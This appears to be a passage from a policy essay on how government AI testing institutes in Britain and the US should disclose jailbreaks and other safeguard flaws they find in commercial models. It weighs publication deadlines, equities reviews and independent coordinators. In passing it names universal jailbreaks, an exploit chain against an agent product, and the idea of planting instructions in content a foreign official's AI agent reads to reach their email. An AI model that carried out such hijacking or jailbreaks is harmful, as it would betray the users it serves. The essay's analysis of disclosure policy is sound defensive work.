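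Ministers in London cite commercial confidence as well as security when they decline to discuss tests. In January 2026, an MP asked only whether the institute had assessed xAI's Grok for harms before launch, not what it had found. Narayan, the AI minister, replied in February that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Yet a question from earlier in January, also in Parallel Parliament's record, treated it as known that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3. MPs can thus learn about a test when a company wants them to. A developer has a fair claim to secrecy about an unreleased model, but that claim weakens at launch. After that, refusing to comment also protects companies that never submitted their models or whose models did badly.

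The third reason is that testers depend on voluntary access. There is little public evidence that companies punish testers for publishing. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute weeks after the incident report about Mythos 5. Later reports attributed the decision to a White House request, and the institute regained access after 17 days. The institute's other disclosures do not appear to have reduced its access much either. Anthropic gave it the launch version of Fable 5 to test a few months after the February post, and OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 after it had publicised the jailbreak of GPT-5.5. But a tester might soften or drop a report out of caution, and outsiders would not know.

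Secrecy hurts the people who buy and use these systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, protection varied across the companies whose systems the institute had tested. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which companies were better. Other developers also lose time. At some point between May and August 2025, the institute found settings in OpenAI's products that let content avoid moderation. Competitors who might have made the same mistake could not read about it until 12 September.

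Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that secrecy also hides from policymakers how quickly companies respond. They want a third party to publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Those figures would fill several of the table's emptiest columns without describing any attacks.

### What legislators and requesters have obtained

In March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release, according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no figure that Parliament could check, and his statement did not cover weaknesses that remained unfixed at release. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a repair that the institute had been unable to verify.

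In June he told Parliament that the largest study yet of attacks on AI agents had identified "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Parallel Parliament. Raconteur's figure of 62,000 probably comes from the same study and seems to count each successful attempt separately. OpenAI's "more than a dozen" reports in 2025 each described a weakness in detail. An MP could not tell how many weaknesses remain open by comparing the two numbers.

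Members of both parties in Congress have complained about CAISI's silence. Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help future researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August to ask why officials had blocked the centre's assessments and removed documents about its testing agreements, and he wanted answers by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that the centre no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. In the letter, he also quoted the July assessment of Kimi K3 (Khanna, 2026).

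On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy filed freedom-of-information requests for records on the oversight of frontier models with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury and two White House offices. The first item in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) is the full text of a voluntary framework for disclosure and pre-release review, which an official had described as complete by 1 August. By 1 September the group had gone to court over the requests (Protect Democracy, 2026). It did not send a request to NIST, which houses CAISI, so even if the group wins in full, it might get the rules for reporting but none of the reports.

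No freedom-of-information response about the British institute's unpublished findings appears to be public. A government auditor could read the reports in confidence and publish only the number of weaknesses, the dates and the share that passed a retest. Narayan did not mention such an audit in any answer.

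## Should government finders follow the software rules?

An auditor would be less necessary if government testers followed the usual rules for software flaws and published by a fixed date, whether or not the developer was ready. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several versions of these rules for AI, mostly to help outsiders who find flaws in commercial systems. Government testers are in a different position because they depend on developers for access and work for governments that might want to use a weakness or take the product off the market.

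### What the rules would add

Companies currently set their own timetables for repairing safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even an established tester such as FAR.AI gets no guarantee that a company will act on a finding. A disclosure deadline would give the company a reason to repair the weakness before its customers heard about it.

The government cases give this argument only weak support. OpenAI repaired the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, apparently without a deadline. But companies that volunteer for government testing are probably more responsive than most, so deadlines would matter more for other companies.

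Many AI companies have no public way to receive a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 264 companies, taken from product lists compiled by the market research firm Gartner, and found none at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and those policies often excluded safeguard weaknesses. Of these policies, 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it. Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models had no channel.

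News of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may reach only one of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher could need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations. A government institute can spare that time, but its testing agreement may stop it from telling anyone other than the developer.

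Publication by the finder matters more for hosted AI systems than for most software. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users cannot easily tell which version of a hosted model they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. Anyone can still install an old copy of Linux and test the Dirty Pipe flaw, but once a chatbot has been fixed, outsiders have only the developer's account and whatever the finder recorded.

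*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors who want developers to pay for reports and to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Government testers do not need the payments because they have salaries, and they have less need of the promise because developers have usually given them permission.

Longpre and Appel also distinguish evaluators by their independence, from a company's own staff, through contractors, to researchers with no contract. The institutes fit more than one category. CAISI was an outsider when it downloaded GLM-5.2, but it works under an agreement when OpenAI gives it an unreleased model. Under such an agreement, it cannot set deadlines as freely as Project Zero, which can usually test a product without permission.

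### Repairs that are never complete

Google objects to any disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and say that the company relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. When they tried these tools, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gave no acknowledgement, and a legal form with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

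Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence partly supports each side. Anthropic greatly reduced the success of later attacks by training a classifier on earlier ones, although both sets came from the same exercise. But the British institute found new universal jailbreaks in every reported round of testing on GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had responded to the previous ones. A company can often stop a reported attack in days but still need months to deal with the underlying weakness.

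Google is right that repairs can take months, and that is a reason to allow a longer embargo for some of them. It does not explain why a company should have no channel for receiving the report. Google also accepts related reports. According to Longpre and colleagues, its vulnerability programme covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

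Deadlines have already worked for at least one flaw in a model's behaviour. Cattell and colleagues describe a Google paper on an attack that made ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. But the attack exposed data rather than getting the model to give dangerous help, so publishing the method was less risky than publishing most jailbreaks.

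A deadline could also encourage hurried repairs that block little more than the reported attack. A government notice should therefore include the results of a retest using variations of the attack that the tester had withheld. If the tester couldn't run a retest, as with GPT-5.5, it should state that in the notice.

Cattell and colleagues propose that a reporting system store the evidence from each accepted report and rerun it automatically at intervals. Each rerun could add a date and a result to the original notice.

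CSET expects repairs to machine-learning systems to be slow and partial, and recommends that disclosures focus on mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing the flaw. It wants finders to inform users as well as vendors. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a chatbot could warn business customers that one kind of attack still sometimes works, and advise them to add their own monitoring while the developer works on a complete repair.

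### Publishing something an attacker can use

The stronger objection is that publishing a jailbreak could give dangerous help to people who would not have found it themselves. People at risk from a published software flaw can usually protect themselves by updating the product, but people at risk from a published jailbreak often have no update they can install.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), from an industry consortium that measures AI systems, treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged the materials by the worst harm they could realistically cause, rather than the harm they would typically cause. It withheld the specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code, but published an overall grade for each system and showed how well each category of attack worked across all the systems combined.

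Testers can therefore publish the result without the method. The software rules do not require a working attack either, and the British institute withheld its own attack in February 2026. The benchmark team could pool results from many systems, but a notice about one company's product gives attackers a hint about where to look, though only a modest one if the chatbot is popular.

CSET recommends that finders put more effort into providing working attacks, because organisations often adapt a model to their own needs and cannot otherwise tell whether their version is vulnerable. This advice suits some weaknesses better than others. A company that runs an AI agent could use a working attack to test its protection against hijacking, ideally after receiving it privately. But a working jailbreak for weapons instructions would mostly help people who wanted the instructions.

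CSET was also less worried about misuse because attacks on machine-learning systems tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed that this is no longer a safe assumption.

### The risk of losing access

A developer that dislikes a deadline can stop inviting the tester. The public would lose more if work like the British institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards ended than it would gain from a few published dates.

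An institute could reduce the risk by putting the same publication terms in every agreement. Developers would accept the terms before anyone knew which models had weaknesses, and the tester would not have to decide whether to annoy a particular company. But a company could still refuse to sign. If a British institute insisted on a deadline and CAISI, its American counterpart, did not, a developer that wanted a government test could go to CAISI instead.

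The objection is stronger the more the tester wants to publish. Developers could reasonably refuse to let it describe an unreleased safeguard in detail. They have less reason to refuse a notice that gives only the product, the date of the report, the general type of weakness and the status of the fix. Anthropic already makes a larger concession by letting outsiders publish jailbreaks of Fable 5 once they have coordinated the timing.

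### What the British agencies recommended to developers

The AI Security Institute considered the software rules in *From bugs to bypasses*, a post it published with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025. The post explores how far cybersecurity approaches can help with generative AI. Kate S, who directs the NCSC's research on the security of AI, and Robert Kirk, a scientist at the institute, wrote it.

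The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* helps organisations set up a way to receive reports, such as a dedicated email address. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* describes how it was adapted for safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which offer rewards, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, which presumably do not.

Infosecurity Magazine lists three of their principles. A programme should define its scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. The developer should look for weaknesses itself, and deal with those it finds, before inviting others to look. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, so the developer might give each one its own identifier and provide tools for copying and sharing the evidence.

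The two agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left several questions for further research, including how public a programme should be, how to judge a weakness without knowing where customers will use the model, and whether companies could work together on attacks that affect several models.

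The advice is voluntary guidance for developers and does not bind either institute. The published accounts contain no deadline for the institute's own findings and no promise to publish them. CAISI had no part in the advice.

The institute could still apply the same principles to its own reports. It could give each weakness an identifier when reporting it to a developer, then use that identifier in public once any embargo ends. It could also define in advance what it counts as a universal jailbreak. Such a definition would have made its results on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 easier to compare.

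### A government that wants to keep the weakness

A private finder who reports a flaw usually wants the vendor to fix it, but a government may prefer to leave it open for its intelligence agencies to use. Both countries have a procedure, called an equities process, for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. "Equity" here means an interest that one part of government has in the outcome, although IPCO's *The Equities Process* also uses the word for the vulnerability itself.

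The White House's November 2017 *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* sets the US rules for flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Agencies should give priority to the public's cybersecurity and disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Officials can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy, such as sending out protective advice without revealing the flaw, limiting how the government uses it, or telling allied governments at a classified level.

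The review board includes the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and CAISI's parent agency, the Commerce Department. According to *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017), by the privacy group EPIC, the government tells the company within seven business days, when possible, if the board votes to disclose, and the NSA must publish a report on the decisions every year.

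In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ runs the process. GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) published it for the first time and acknowledged that GCHQ does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said the default was to disclose. He said an exception could be made if there was an overriding intelligence case or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*.

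Intelligence experts consider each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board and then to an oversight committee, according to Tech Monitor. Townsend writes that the head of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, has the final say. Officials review every decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Since December 2022, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, has also had a legal duty to check the process.

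### Whether the equities processes cover AI safeguards

Neither government appears to have said whether its process covers AI safeguards. The US rules apply to flaws in "information systems and technologies", which would easily include the two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It is less clear that they cover jailbreaks. The definition of a vulnerability used for CVE numbers, like CVSS, concerns damage to the flawed system itself, and giving advice on weapons may not damage a chatbot. The US process has its own rules, but its officials are used to thinking of flaws this way.

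The exceptions to the US process make a jailbreak even less likely to go through it. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), they include several categories of "misuse". A jailbreak might fall into one of these, since the attacker uses the ordinary text box in a way the developer did not intend. The foundation also mentions an exception for vulnerabilities that foreign partners disclose to the United States. A jailbreak that the British institute shared with CAISI might therefore skip the normal review, although agencies would have to report it for a classified annex.

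Non-disclosure agreements and memoranda of understanding with companies can also restrict the government's decision to disclose, according to a clause quoted by TechTarget. CAISI tests unreleased models under such agreements, so an agreement with one company might prevent the board from warning another about a jailbreak. In Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, one critic called similar exceptions a potential loophole because non-disclosure agreements are reportedly very common in this field.

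The British process covers vulnerabilities known to GCHQ, but the AI Security Institute belongs to a different department. The institute's findings would presumably enter the process only if they reached GCHQ, which could happen because the institute works closely with the NCSC. There is a precedent for keeping them out, since the NCSC has said, according to Townsend, that flaws outsiders report through its disclosure service stay outside the equities process. Nobody has said publicly whether the institute would count as an outsider.

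An intelligence agency would probably have little use for most jailbreaks, because it could get a model without refusals by asking a cooperative developer for a helpful-only version or by removing the refusals from an open-weight model. Agent hijacking is more tempting because an agency that could plant instructions in something a foreign official's AI agent reads might get into the official's email. CAISI's exploit chain against ChatGPT Agent was close to that kind of tool, so a review would have had to weigh disclosing it against keeping it for intelligence use.

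The review could also delay repairs. If CAISI had sent the ChatGPT Agent chain to the board, and the board had immediately voted to disclose it, OpenAI might still have waited seven business days to hear about flaws that it repaired in one. When a developer gives testers access, the simplest rule would be to report the weaknesses they find directly to that developer, without the review. Otherwise a company that gave CAISI access might be helping to build a tool for the NSA, and it would soon stop giving access.

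### A government that can also restrict the product

If a vendor won't cooperate, someone who finds a software flaw can usually do no more than publish it. Because the US government could take Fable 5 off the market, it had far more influence over Anthropic than Project Zero has ever had over Microsoft, and it did not need a publication deadline to get the company's attention.

That power may change what the other companies tell testers. If a report can lead to a ban, a developer has more reason to dispute the severity of the finding and to show testers less next time, while a competitor has more reason to send officials alarming reports. Neither effect is certain. Anthropic has promised the government more access since the suspension, though by then officials had shown that they could act against its product.

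Dated written reports would have prevented much of the dispute over the 12 June phone call. Under the software rules, officials would also have given Anthropic a stated time to respond. They could have shortened it in an emergency, but only by saying they believed attacks were under way, which would have turned the suspicion about China into a claim that somebody could examine.

It would also help to separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether it stays on sale. The testers would report what an attack can do, and another office would decide on restrictions after hearing from the developer. Developers would still know that a finding could lead to a restriction, but the testers could promise not to impose one themselves.

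Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel for disputes between the person who reports a flaw and the company. The panel could examine sensitive evidence that neither side would show the other. With suitable clearances, it might have looked at both Anthropic's comparison with other models and the government's reasons for alarm. As proposed, though, the panel would judge a flaw against the company's own statement of the system's purpose and of the problems the company does not intend to fix soon. A developer could avoid many complaints by listing jailbreaks among those problems.

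### One finding under four arrangements

Suppose a government tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets useful help with cyber-attacks from a chatbot company A already sells. On day 5, the tester finds that it also works on the public chatbot of company B, which has no agreement with the tester's institute. By day 20, company A's classifier blocks 99% of attempts, but a redesign to stop the whole class of attack will take six months. Company B has not replied to the tester's emails.

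| Arrangement | When company A hears | When company B hears | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case discretion | Day 0 | Day 5 at the earliest, if the agreement with A allows it | Anything from a full paper to nothing, at a time nobody can predict |
| Fixed deadline with exceptions | Day 0 | Day 5 | On day 45, the kind of weakness, the dates and the state of each repair |
| Equities review | After the review, within seven business days when possible under the US rules | Only if officials decide to tell it | Perhaps a line in an annual report |
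| Independent coordinator | Day 0, if the tester also writes to A directly | After the coordinator has checked the report and identified who is affected | An advisory with an identifier, normally by about day 45 |

Leaving the timing of disclosure to the tester's discretion is close to the present arrangement. The tester can publish quickly when that is safe and wait when it isn't, and people who know the details may well time publication better than they would by following a fixed rule. But the company whose safeguard was tested also has a say, formally or not, and it would prefer that the public hear about the weakness after the redesign. If no account appears for six months, an outsider cannot tell whether the tester was being careful or the company was delaying publication.

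The deadline suits company A's case best. On day 45 the company has a partial repair and a redesign under way, and the notice can include both. The tester withholds the text of the jailbreak for at least as long as the jailbreak still works anywhere.

Company B is a harder case. The tester could leave Company B's name out of the first notice and add it after a second, shorter deadline. The rule would also need exceptions for evidence of active attacks, for answers that amount to weapons instructions, and for cases where even naming the class of weakness would reveal the method. The tester should publish how often it uses these exceptions, because without that figure a rule with enough exceptions would in effect leave disclosure to the tester's discretion.

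An equities review is least useful in this case. Company A has millions of users and someone else could find the jailbreak, so officials would almost certainly vote to disclose it, and the review would only delay disclosure. A review makes more sense for flaws that an intelligence agency finds on its own, without access from a developer, and that officials have a reason to keep secret. If officials do keep a weakness in an AI system secret, the British rule of reconsidering the decision within twelve months would be far too slow, since developers may replace the model several times in a year.

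### How ready a coordinator is

An independent coordinator would be most useful for company B, which might take an email from CERT/CC more seriously than one from a foreign institute. In 2025, Longpre and Appel argued for a dedicated Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive standard reports and pass them to everyone who could help, from data providers to companies that host models. It would also set how long to wait before publishing sensitive flaws and help decide on requests for more time. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners.

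The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would also check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. Government testers would need neither service. But because the clearinghouse would receive reports from everyone, it might notice that a jailbreak the institute found in May was one a student had reported in April.

FLARE-AI, the tool released in July 2026, provides part of this. It begins with three yes-or-no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. It then asks for up to 30 pieces of information, six of them required. It uses the answers to build a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, databases and security bodies should receive it. The person reporting the flaw chooses among them. The system does not keep a copy, because a central store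 of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers.

If the report goes to CERT/CC, specialists there review it and, if they think disclosure is justified, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also publish a note about the flaw and assign it a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The known AI cases lack such an identifier.

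The tool was not ready for this job when it appeared. Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. The 32 organisations the team consulted included CERT/CC, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but neither government testing institute. The form sends people with child sexual abuse material to the appropriate authorities so that they don't submit it, but its opening questions do not single out weapons instructions. An institute would need a rule for handling weapons instructions before it used the form. It would probably do better to contact CERT/CC's staff directly and agree in advance how to send dangerous evidence.

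CERT/CC also has a close relationship with the US government, which might bother a British tester or a Chinese developer, and it cannot make company B reply. But it can reach many companies at once and publish on a date that neither the tester nor company A controls.

The institutes could use several of these arrangements together. In the example, the tester would report to company A directly on day 0 and ask the coordinator to find company B and anyone else affected. The tester would keep its discretion over the technical details but publish the basic facts by a fixed date. Most of this needs no new law or technology, only a clause in each testing agreement that the company is willing to sign.
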